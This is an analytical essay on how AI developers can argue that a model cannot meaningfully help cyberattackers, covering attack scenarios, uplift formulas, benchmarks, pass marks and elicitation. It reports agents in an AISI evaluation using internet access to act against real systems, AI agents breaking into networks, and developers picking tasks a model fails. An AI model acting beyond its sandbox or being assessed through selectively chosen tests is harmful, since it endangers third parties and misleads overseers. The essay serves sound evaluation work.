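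If a model that is excellent at finding flaws and useless at everything else raises both attackers' chance at that step to 90%, the novice's overall success rate rises to 0.9% and the expert's to 72.9%. Both are nine times as likely to succeed as before, but the novice still almost always fails. A developer that tested only the novice's scenario could easily conclude that the model was harmless.

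It is unclear whether real models help experts more than they help novices. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern across nine scenarios. However, most of their estimates came from language models simulating experts, so this is weak evidence either way.

The rule works well for a model that fails every step when testers try the steps separately, since such a model would be of little help to any attacker. If the model does one step well, the developer could add scenarios with attackers who can do every step except that one. Keeping the low-skill scenarios would still make sense, partly because the evidence about them is better. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what attackers up to OC3 can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do.

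### Harm without a change of tier

As Goemans and colleagues admit, a model can add to the harm without raising anyone to a higher tier. One way is by increasing the number of attacks, which Murray and colleagues measure as volume uplift:

V = (N₁ × a₁) / (N₀ × a₀)

N is the number of attackers and a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, with the subscript 1 for a world with the model and 0 for one without it. Suppose 200 apprentices each make 10 attempts a year without the model. With its help they make 40 each, as do another 100 apprentices who join in because the work has become easier. Attempts rise from 2,000 to 12,000, so V is 6. If 5% of attempts succeed in both worlds, successful attacks rise from 100 to 600. Under the template's definition, there has still been no uplift, because every attacker is still an apprentice.

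Factors other than skill may limit how many attacks each attacker attempts. In the estimates by Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk. According to the simulated experts, fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back.

The definition also omits speed. If a company takes 14 days to install a fix and a practitioner needs 20 days to write an exploit for the flaw, the fix is in place before the exploit is ready. A model that cuts the work to 10 days gives the practitioner four days to attack, again without any change of tier. Rodriguez and colleagues, who group speed and scale as "throughput uplift", judged in 2025 that frontier AI was mainly increasing the speed and scale of attacks rather than giving attackers breakthrough abilities. If they were right, the template's definition left out the main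 way AI was helping attackers at the time.

An AI system acting alone, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, does not fit any of the seven tiers. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered such attacks speculative. To include such an attack in the list, a developer could replace the attacker's tier with a description of the model's situation, including its tools, its computing budget and the systems it can reach.

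### Starting from the cost of real attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues choose scenarios by looking for the parts of an attack that normally take the most time or expertise, because they argue that the main danger is AI making those parts much easier. They selected seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and data on past incidents. They divided each type into the seven phases of the "cyberattack chain", a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The chain starts with reconnaissance and weaponisation (preparing the malicious code) and ends with the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

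To find the expensive phases, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a median Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and made up about 36% of the cost on average, while reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged about 19%.

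If weaponisation takes 36% of an attack's cost and a model makes it free, the same budget pays for about 56% more attacks (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Eliminating the cost of installation, about 3% of the total, would pay for only about 3% more. Under this approach, a developer tests the model on the expensive phases and measures how much time or effort it saves, including on neglected skills such as avoiding detection.

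The method is a useful check on the easiest-first rule because it identifies the steps where a skilled attacker would most want help. It is less informative about novices. A phase that takes a Google expert one day might be impossible for a data analyst, yet it would not show up as a bottleneck. The estimates may also be far too high for states. RAND points out that states build hacking tools once and use them many times, so they don't start each attack from scratch.

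### Starting from expected losses

Murray and colleagues, several of them from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, try to estimate the damage in dollars. For each scenario, the expected yearly loss is

R = N × a × p × L

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, L is the loss from each success, and N and a mean the same as before. This goes further than a calculation with a fixed number of attempts, because AI can change all four factors. To get p, they break the attack into steps and multiply the chance of success at each step, given success at the one before.

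The nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by a top-tier state. Three involve attackers at OC3, the level missing from the template. Within each of two pairs, the attackers and method are the same but the targets differ in size, to test whether AI lets attackers attack larger ones.

In one scenario, a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in a public-facing application, steals its data and demands a ransom. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates, playing five different experts. Murray and colleagues combined the estimates by random sampling to get a range of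 possible losses.

A developer following this method would run the two benchmarks, find the hardest task its model could solve and look up the expected loss in each scenario. With the best models of autumn 2025, the expected loss was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the simulated experts had to infer it from hacking tasks.

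Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They had estimates from both human and simulated experts for the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. A developer that relied on the simulated estimates might therefore make its model look safer than human experts would judge it to be. For now, the method is probably more useful for finding scenarios a developer has overlooked than for setting a limit on losses.

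It also pays little attention to how defenders might respond. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar probability model, and its phishing case study does discuss AI-enabled countermeasures. For phishing, a developer using this approach would assess separately whether the AI model writes convincing messages, personalises them and automates the infrastructure behind them.

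### Attacks that nobody has published

A developer working from public sources may miss a serious scenario because governments keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues list this possibility as a defeater. Public information is probably least complete for the most capable attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Records of ordinary cybercrime are also incomplete. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often stay quiet to protect their reputations.

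The secrecy matters mainly because a model's abilities may be uneven. A model might do badly on every public scenario and still supply the missing step in an attack that only an intelligence agency knows about. If the easiest-first rule always held, a model that could not help with the basic attacks, which are public, could not help with the secret ones either.

Goemans and colleagues suggest working with the government, particularly national cyber agencies. An agency could read the developer's list of scenarios and ask for another without explaining why. RAND's report similarly includes a few methods with no public evidence behind them, because several experts testified that attackers had used them. But an outside reviewer cannot check the agency's reasons and has to trust it. An agency might also withhold a method it uses itself. And it can only advise on methods it knows about, so the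 developer has to rely on monitoring after release to detect attacks that are new to everyone.

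## Choosing test tasks and pass marks

Once a developer has a list of attack scenarios, it has to choose proxy tasks to stand in for the real work and a pass mark, the score at which it would have to treat the model as dangerous. The developer then reasons that a model able to do the real work would reach the pass mark, so a model that scores below it cannot do that work.

Goemans and colleagues support the opening "if" statement with two claims. The first is that the tasks represent real hacking, either because they involve the same steps or because success at them predicts success at real hacking. The second is that the pass mark separates harmless scores from scores that would mean the model could usefully help an attacker.

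For an inability argument, the tasks can be easier than real attacks. AISI points out that its cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that cannot get through an undefended network is unlikely to do better against a defended one. Tasks that are too hard, faulty or about the wrong skill are unsuitable, because a dangerous model might fail them.

Failing the tasks is stronger evidence that a model can't help with an attack if the tasks require the same skills as the attack. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model could help the data analyst attack the water company, and a model without that ability would fail the tasks 90% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model has it to about 2%. But if the tasks are mostly cryptography puzzles, which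 the attack doesn't require, and a model with the ability would fail them 40% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 16%.

### What failure on each kind of test would show

| Kind of test | What a failure suggests | How the model might still be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The model lacks knowledge or gives bad advice | As an agent, it could look things up and learn from failed attempts |
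| Capture-the-flag tasks | It cannot solve small, self-contained break-ins | It might be good at something the tasks leave out, such as deceiving people |
| Exploit-writing benchmarks | It cannot turn a known flaw into a working attack | It might find flaws for someone who can exploit them |
| Cyber ranges | It cannot complete a long attack by itself | It might do most of the steps and need a person for the rest |
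| Real software with no planted flaw | Very little, unless someone knows there was a flaw to find | The software may have had no flaws left that anyone could find |

Question sets require the fewest resources of these. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, wrote 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot, such as how to search part of a Linux system for stored access keys. The best of three models from 2024 got 55% right. The grading relied partly on matching expected text, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if the wording was unusual. Such errors make a model look weaker than it is, which could lead evaluators to accept an inability argument for a dangerous model.

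The template uses capture-the-flag tasks, partly because designers can make them as hard as they like. AISI sorts its tasks into four tiers, named after the template's attacker types: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The strongest models now solve nearly all of Cybench, the best-known public set. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which compares about 15 cyber tests, describes it as essentially saturated by Claude Mythos Preview, meaning that the best models score about as high as possible and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is saturated too. In that test, a model gets a description of one of 1,507 old vulnerabilities and has to make the vulnerable program crash.

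Exploit-writing benchmarks are harder because a model must go beyond causing a crash and take control of the machine. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine used in web browsers, and gives credit for each of 16 capabilities that a model gains on the way to running its own code. This partial credit shows how far a model is from success. ExploitGym has 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. According to Anthropic, researchers at four universities and institutes built it as a follow-on to CyberGym, with contributions from staff at three AI companies.

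Neither exploit benchmark was saturated in June 2026, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 still showed a substantial gap between that model and Claude Opus 5 on both. But the maximum score on ExploitGym is well under 100%. Its designers told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the benchmark requires. If a developer set its pass mark at 75% of all 898 flaws, probably no model could ever reach it.

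Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine the steps of an attack. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long tasks from the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Completing none is decent evidence that a model cannot carry out a whole attack alone. Ranges are also becoming too easy. In December 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with no planted route in.

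Real software is the most realistic test, but failure on it is the hardest to interpret. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Since curl is among the most heavily audited programs, there may have been little left to find. The same uncertainty affects AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, in which models looked for configuration errors in AISI's own research platform.

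Testers can avoid this problem by using software with a recently patched flaw, because they then know the flaw existed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code, and the model built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This method tests only exploitation, though. Finding vulnerabilities in source code is half of what the template's worked example requires, and in June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for it.

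Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now last for months. This leaves little evidence to support an inability argument for the strongest models. But if a small, weaker model fails most of Cybench, the failure is as informative as it would have been in 2024, however well other models do.

### A worked example

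Suppose a developer wants to test whether its model would make a data analyst as capable as a security apprentice. It has 50 tasks on finding vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them. It recruits data analysts and security apprentices, lets them use only internet search, and records each group's average scores. It then tests the model in three ways. All the numbers in this example are invented.

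| Who took the test | Finding | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with internet search | 12% | 4% |
| Apprentices with internet search (the pass mark) | 40% | 24% |
| The model working alone | 22% | 10% |
| The model with hints from a tester | 28% | 14% |
| Non-experts with the model | 30% | 16% |

The model makes non-experts two and a half times as good at finding vulnerabilities and four times as good at exploiting them. But every score that involves the model is below the apprentices' score, so the developer can claim that the model does not raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level.

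Now suppose the apprentices took the test for a flat fee on a Friday afternoon, and many gave up early. With a prize and two weeks, they would have scored 60% and 44%. The pass marks were therefore too low. This is a safe mistake, because the model is even further below a real apprentice than it seemed. But if the apprentices had scored only 28% on finding vulnerabilities, the non-experts with the model would have beaten them, and the developer would have had to give up a true claim.

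The dangerous mistake is to give the people using the model too little time. Suppose the apprentices had their prize and two weeks, and scored 40%, while the non-experts had only one afternoon with the model and scored lower. Given the same two weeks, the non-experts might have reached 46%. The developer would have concluded that its model was safe when it could help an analyst perform as well as an apprentice.

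Giving everyone one afternoon would be fairer but might still mislead. A model's speed matters more when time is short, and a novice may need days to learn to use the model well. The template's non-expert has several weeks, and an experiment that long would be expensive. Goemans and colleagues accept that volunteers' motivation and circumstances may never match those of real attackers, and they let developers support a baseline with expert estimates as well as experiments.

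A baseline can also be too high, which is dangerous because it raises the pass mark. A developer could easily make this mistake by taking its human scores from recent hacking contests. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines six years of data from student contests at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2026 the median time to solve a first hard challenge was five minutes. The organiser, CyLab Security Academy, thinks AI assistance is the most plausible main reason for the change from earlier years, and some contestants had AI agents attempt the challenges. A developer that used these scores as its unaided human baseline would partly be comparing its model with other AI models.

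An average score can also hide a dangerous strength. The model in the example found 11 of the 50 vulnerabilities when it worked alone, a score of 22%. If ten of the tasks involved websites, it might have solved all ten and one of the other 40. It would then be an excellent assistant for an attacker who only needed to get in through a website. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater, and a developer can partly answer it by setting a pass mark for each skill.

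### Testing the model alone or with people

Automated tests are cheap, easy to repeat and relevant to an attacker who runs the model as an agent. If a tester gives hints or restarts the agent when it gets stuck, the result is relevant to an attacker who supervises the model. Too many hints will exaggerate what the model can do, but in an inability argument it is safer to overestimate the model's ability than to underestimate it.

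In a human uplift experiment, some people attempt the tasks with the model and others without it. This is the most direct test of the claim about the data analyst, but it is slow and expensive, and it works only if the participants are about as skilled and determined as the attackers they represent. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the AI alone and both together. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes one such comparison, in which contestants with an AI assistant attempted the same 17 new challenges as autonomous agents.

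*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early uplift experiment that Meta ran for its Llama 3 model with 62 of the company's employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge without the model and then an hour on a similar challenge with it. The novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, while the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

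This was weak evidence of inability even for a 2024 model. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice from the first hour may have made it look more helpful than it was. But it may have looked less helpful because the second hour sometimes ran into participants' meetings, and because some people waited for the model to finish long answers, thinking the observers wanted complete output. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment could detect only large effects. The experts' result also explains why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift", a word that implies an improvement the evidence doesn't always show, as its main term.

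AISI commissioned a larger experiment from RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave AI tools to half of 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. The tools included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three complete attacks. The completion rate for the easiest attack was higher with AI access, by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

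The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the models gave no meaningful help. Suppose 30% of 50 novices finish without AI, and 48% of another 50 finish with it. The difference is 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +37 points, so the model might not help at all, or it might more than double the success rate. To support an inability claim, the top of the interval has to be below the level that would matter.

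The models' refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. A developer making an inability argument would have to run the experiment on a version of the model that does not refuse.

RAND then repeated the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The researchers' prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agents solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for under $20 in total. Human participants, who had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, had nearly always failed the harder challenges.

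RAND changed both the models and how it used them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each. Either way, the uplift experiment was out of date as a guide to risk by the time RAND published it in May 2026. A developer that relies on an uplift experiment with a chatbot should at least run an agent on the same tasks. Testers also need to reset the practice systems after every attempt, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on an earlier model's break-in.

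### Models against human competitors

Hacking contests are a cheaper way to compare a model with people, and their challenges are new. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, entered GPT-5 in three live contests. The researchers pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding agent, and when ChatGPT gave a wrong solution they showed it the error message. In the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the hardest contests of 2025, GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. It finished between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world.

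A result like this is enough to refute an inability argument about contest-style hacking, but contest results are much less useful for supporting one. A rank depends on who else enters, and contestants range from beginners to world-class teams, so a low rank doesn't show that a model is worse than an apprentice. Solve times are also misleading. One cryptography challenge took GPT-5 35 minutes and the median successful team almost six hours, but the clock for human teams started when the organisers published the challenge, whether or not anyone was working on it.

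Some of GPT-5's human rivals may also have had help from AI. At another event, Reworr and colleagues saw at least a quarter of participants using AI. By 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams in one large contest used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

NeuroGrid, a contest in November 2025, separated teams using supervised AI agents from human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits the worry that AI helps weaker attackers most. But teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more motivated or more skilled.

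### The objection that tests do not measure risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, argue that tests of ability measure only part of the risk, because harm also depends on how many attackers adopt the model and what they do with it. Language models could write good phishing emails by 2023, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports that year. Phishing fell sharply after a provider of free web domains closed. They infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited criminals. In their own test, models answered about 90% of the attackers' questions and got about half right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as only moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques but didn't enable complete novices to carry out whole attacks.

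This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger. It weakens an inability argument much less, because that argument depends on low scores. If a model really cannot do something, criminals cannot use it for that purpose, however many of them want to.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves discuss another reply: nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threats, so broad testing serves as an early warning. They agree that any risk framework will miss things, but say researchers still have to set priorities. Their evidence about attackers is also old. They wrote before agents could solve RAND's hardest challenges for a few dollars, and by May 2026 Aguirre and colleagues had reported that the first real cases of misuse had been observed.

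Part of the objection does apply to low scores. Some scammers deliberately write suspicious emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing a model's emails are would then measure the wrong skill, and a model could fail it and still be useful to those scammers. Test designers can avoid this by basing tasks on records of what attackers do, preferably with help from people who investigate attacks.

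Lukošiūtė and Swanda also want tests to record costs and to compare models with tools that attackers already have. Both changes would improve a pass mark. If the mark is based only on the share of tasks solved, a model that solves a task for $2 gets the same credit as one that needs $2,000, though only the cheaper model would be much use to the analyst with a $1,000 budget.

### Picking tasks the model will fail

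A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly. It can do this without cheating, because each set of tasks it tries might be a reasonable choice. Suppose a model is exactly at the danger level, so that its score on any suitable set of tasks is as likely to be below the pass mark as above it. If the developer tries five independent sets and reports the most reassuring result, the chance that the reported score is below the mark is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

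The scoring rules can have the same effect. BB Arena, a commercial benchmark, has 100 private exercises on flaws in websites and in the interfaces between programs. Each exercise has four steps, and a model gets credit only if it completes all four. In November 2026 the leader was Claude Opus 5 with a score of 22, though the top five included no Mythos or GPT-6 model. Strict scoring is reasonable for a contest, but a model that completed three steps of every exercise would score zero, and a developer could present that score as evidence of inability.

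Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the choice of tasks, or that the developer follow an external standard. Better still, outsiders can pick the tests. The British and American government institutes did this for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a comparison with other models on ExploitBench. Government testers have no product to sell, and a test used on several developers' models is harder to tailor to one of them.

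The other safeguard is to fix the tasks, the scoring rules and the pass mark before anyone runs the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends doing this for uplift studies through preregistration, which means publishing or depositing the plan in advance. If the developer in the worked example had written down 40% and 24% beforehand, it could not have decided after a score of 45% that apprentices were really better than that. Preregistration protects less when the developer already knows how the previous model did on the same tasks, because the developer can then guess roughly how the new one will score.

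Neither safeguard helps if the tasks are too hard for everyone. A developer can check for this by giving the tasks to people or another model already known to have the dangerous ability. If skilled apprentices with plenty of time solve none of them, a score of zero from the model is no evidence that it is safe.

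## Finding the most the model can do

A developer can choose sensible scenarios, tasks and pass marks and still underestimate the model's ability because the tester didn't get a good performance out of it. The tester may have written a vague prompt, left out a tool the task needed or stopped the run too early.

Weak elicitation, or testing that fails to bring out a model's full ability, is probably the most common reason an inability argument is wrong. It nearly always makes a model look safer than it is, whereas a badly measured baseline can err in either direction. Even a tester acting in good faith, with a week and the default settings, will usually get less out of a model than attackers who have months and can copy each other.

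### Two low scores that did not last

In two tests from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests Meta released in 2024, a model reads a short program and has to supply an input that exploits a flaw in how the program handles memory. The best scores were 0.05 and 0.24 out of 1. Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically difficult. Meta's prompt asked for a single string in reply, so the model could not reason in writing or try out an answer. Glazunov and Brand's system, Naptime, gave the model tools for browsing code, running Python scripts and inspecting the program as it ran. The model could take 16 steps per attempt and make up to 20 separate attempts, and Naptime checked each answer automatically. The best scores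 rose to 1.00 and 0.76, both from GPT-4 Turbo.

The 0.24 was another model's score, and GPT-4 Turbo started from 0.16. But some programs in the second test had an easy crash that Meta had not intended, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed it. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores with that crash removed.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
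| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt, better crash detection | Not run | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 (with better crash detection) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow test, tools and room to reason accounted for most of the improvement, while allowing 20 attempts with the old prompt helped little. On the other test, better crash detection alone more than doubled the score for a single attempt, so the original low score was partly due to a measurement fault.

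The new scores showed only that the old ones were poor evidence of inability. Glazunov and Brand did not conclude that the models were dangerous. They pointed out that a small exercise always contains a bug, while much of real security research is working out where to look.

Later in 2024, Palisade Research did something similar with InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks. Google DeepMind had reported a score of 29% for Gemini 1.0, and two other groups had reported 40% and 72% for their agents. Palisade's *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 95% using well-known techniques.

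These percentages are not quite comparable. The groups used different models, and two of the earlier groups counted 15 tasks that Palisade left out, mostly because the tasks depended on web resources that were no longer available. Comparing GPT-4o's own scores is fairer. It solved 26 of the 85 remaining tasks in one attempt of ten steps. With better prompts and tools, and up to 30 steps and five attempts, it solved 79. GPT-4o may have seen some of the answers in training, since Palisade's agents occasionally submitted the flag from a different task, but any such exposure would have raised its first score too.

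### How hard a tester has to try

In their template, Goemans and colleagues ask for only as much elicitation as the risk model requires. In practice, this means matching what the attacker in the scenario could foreseeably achieve, not finding the best performance anyone could ever get. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For a sophisticated one, they want state-of-the-art elicitation, including a thorough search for good prompts, fine-tuning, tools such as a web browser, and a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

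The lower standard is more demanding than it sounds, because a novice could foreseeably use whatever tools more skilled people have made publicly available. A data analyst with $1,000 could not design a good scaffold, but could download one. Anyone could also buy the coding agent that RAND used to solve its hardest challenges.

Testers also need a rule for when to stop. Goemans and colleagues tell them to improve the prompts, scaffold and training over several rounds, using a development set of practice tasks kept apart from those used for the final score. They should continue until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no method that would predictably produce a large improvement.

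A spurious failure has little to do with the skill under test. In the original InterCode set-up, agents often found the flag but ran out of steps before they could submit it. Anyone who read the transcripts would have seen the problem, and an attacker would have fixed it in minutes. Palisade's work also illustrates diminishing returns. When four tasks remained unsolved, the researchers built a more elaborate agent that explored several lines of attack in parallel, but it did no better than the simpler one.

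The rule's weakness is that it depends on what the testers know. Scores level off when a team runs out of ideas, just as they do when it reaches the model's limit. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards for AI agents and the forums where developers share techniques, but some people have reasons to keep their improvements private. Goemans and colleagues also want the developer to document the elicitation and give outside reviewers the transcripts of individual runs. A reviewer who finds many careless mistakes in the failed runs has good reason to reject the score.

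### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Improving prompts takes little besides staff time, so there is rarely a good reason to skip it. Small changes can raise scores a lot. Naptime's original prompt did not mention that the program had a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit it, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 over 20 attempts.

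Refusals held back RAND's volunteers and can also lower a model's own score, so testers should use a version without safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of models with their cyber safeguards disabled on the institute's hardest cyber range, which has no planted route in. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Because GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards were off, its failure is much better evidence of a limit on its ability than refusals would have been.

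Tools and scaffolds take engineering time. Palisade's scores improved over several weeks of work, much of it mundane, such as installing programs that the model kept trying to use. Turtayev and colleagues got their biggest improvement by having the model write out its reasoning before each action. The finished agent solved 81 tasks with a setting that made GPT-4o format its commands and answers correctly, and 73 without it.

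A scaffold designed for strong models can make a weak model perform worse. In a single attempt at the corrected memory corruption test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 with Meta's simple prompt and better crash detection, but 0.19 with the Naptime scaffold. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to make so many tool calls in sequence. Since inability arguments are now mostly about weaker models, a developer should try both a simple set-up and an advanced one, and report the higher score. The developer doesn't need to build its own scaffold if good public ones exist and the attacker could not build one either.

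Realistic tools also bring risks. AISI gave agents internet access in one of its cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real systems, and AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI has since tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a tester withholds internet access for safety, the model has fewer tools than the attacker would, and the safety case should include this limitation.

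Repeated attempts matter because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of hacking a target in one attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. This calculation doesn't work for an average success rate over many tasks. GPT-4o solved about 30% of Palisade's tasks in a single attempt with the basic set-up. With a 30% chance at every task, it would have solved 97% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved about 50%, because it could do some tasks fairly often and others hardly ever. The share of tasks that a model never solves is therefore more useful for an inability argument than its average success rate.

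The cost of testing rises in proportion to the number of attempts. A tester needs only one attempt per task if the attacker would get only one, for example because a failure would alert the defenders and they would block the way in.

### Computing budget and The Last Ones

Testers usually measure computing budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent rereads much of its history at every step, so a long attack can use millions of tokens. Most testers set a token limit to keep costs down. These limits mattered little while models got stuck early and made no use of extra tokens.

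That changed with models released from November 2025 onwards, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular. The newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's agents needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of its tasks. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

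The effect is clearest on The Last Ones, a range that AISI built to imitate an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, across 4 subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

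Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. Chance alone could explain the difference between three successes and six. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. An inability argument based on the earlier version might not have held for the later one, even though both had the same name.

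A score at a fixed budget is therefore only a lower bound, unless the tester can show that more tokens would not help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend reporting a curve of scores against budget. They treat a curve as nearly flat if, at the rate of improvement between half the budget and the full budget, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point:

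g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after completing few steps and the newer Mythos Preview near the top. Only Sonnet 4.5's result looks like inability, and even that could change with a better scaffold, since McFadyen and colleagues used one simple design and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

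In the made-up example with the data analyst, the model working alone found 22% of the vulnerabilities, and the pass mark was 40%. Suppose the testers had stopped each run at 5 million tokens, and each doubling of that limit would have added three percentage points. Six doublings, to 320 million tokens per run, would bring the model to the pass mark. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so a 320-million-token run might cost about $64, which the analyst could easily afford. Performance might level off long before then, but the testers would not know that from a single score.

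One of AISI's own tests stops too early to show the most a model can do. To compare models over several years, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens per task, and it states that this understates what they can do. With the limit, GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of the six longest tasks. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. A fixed limit is reasonable for tracking progress, but the resulting scores were not designed to support an inability argument.

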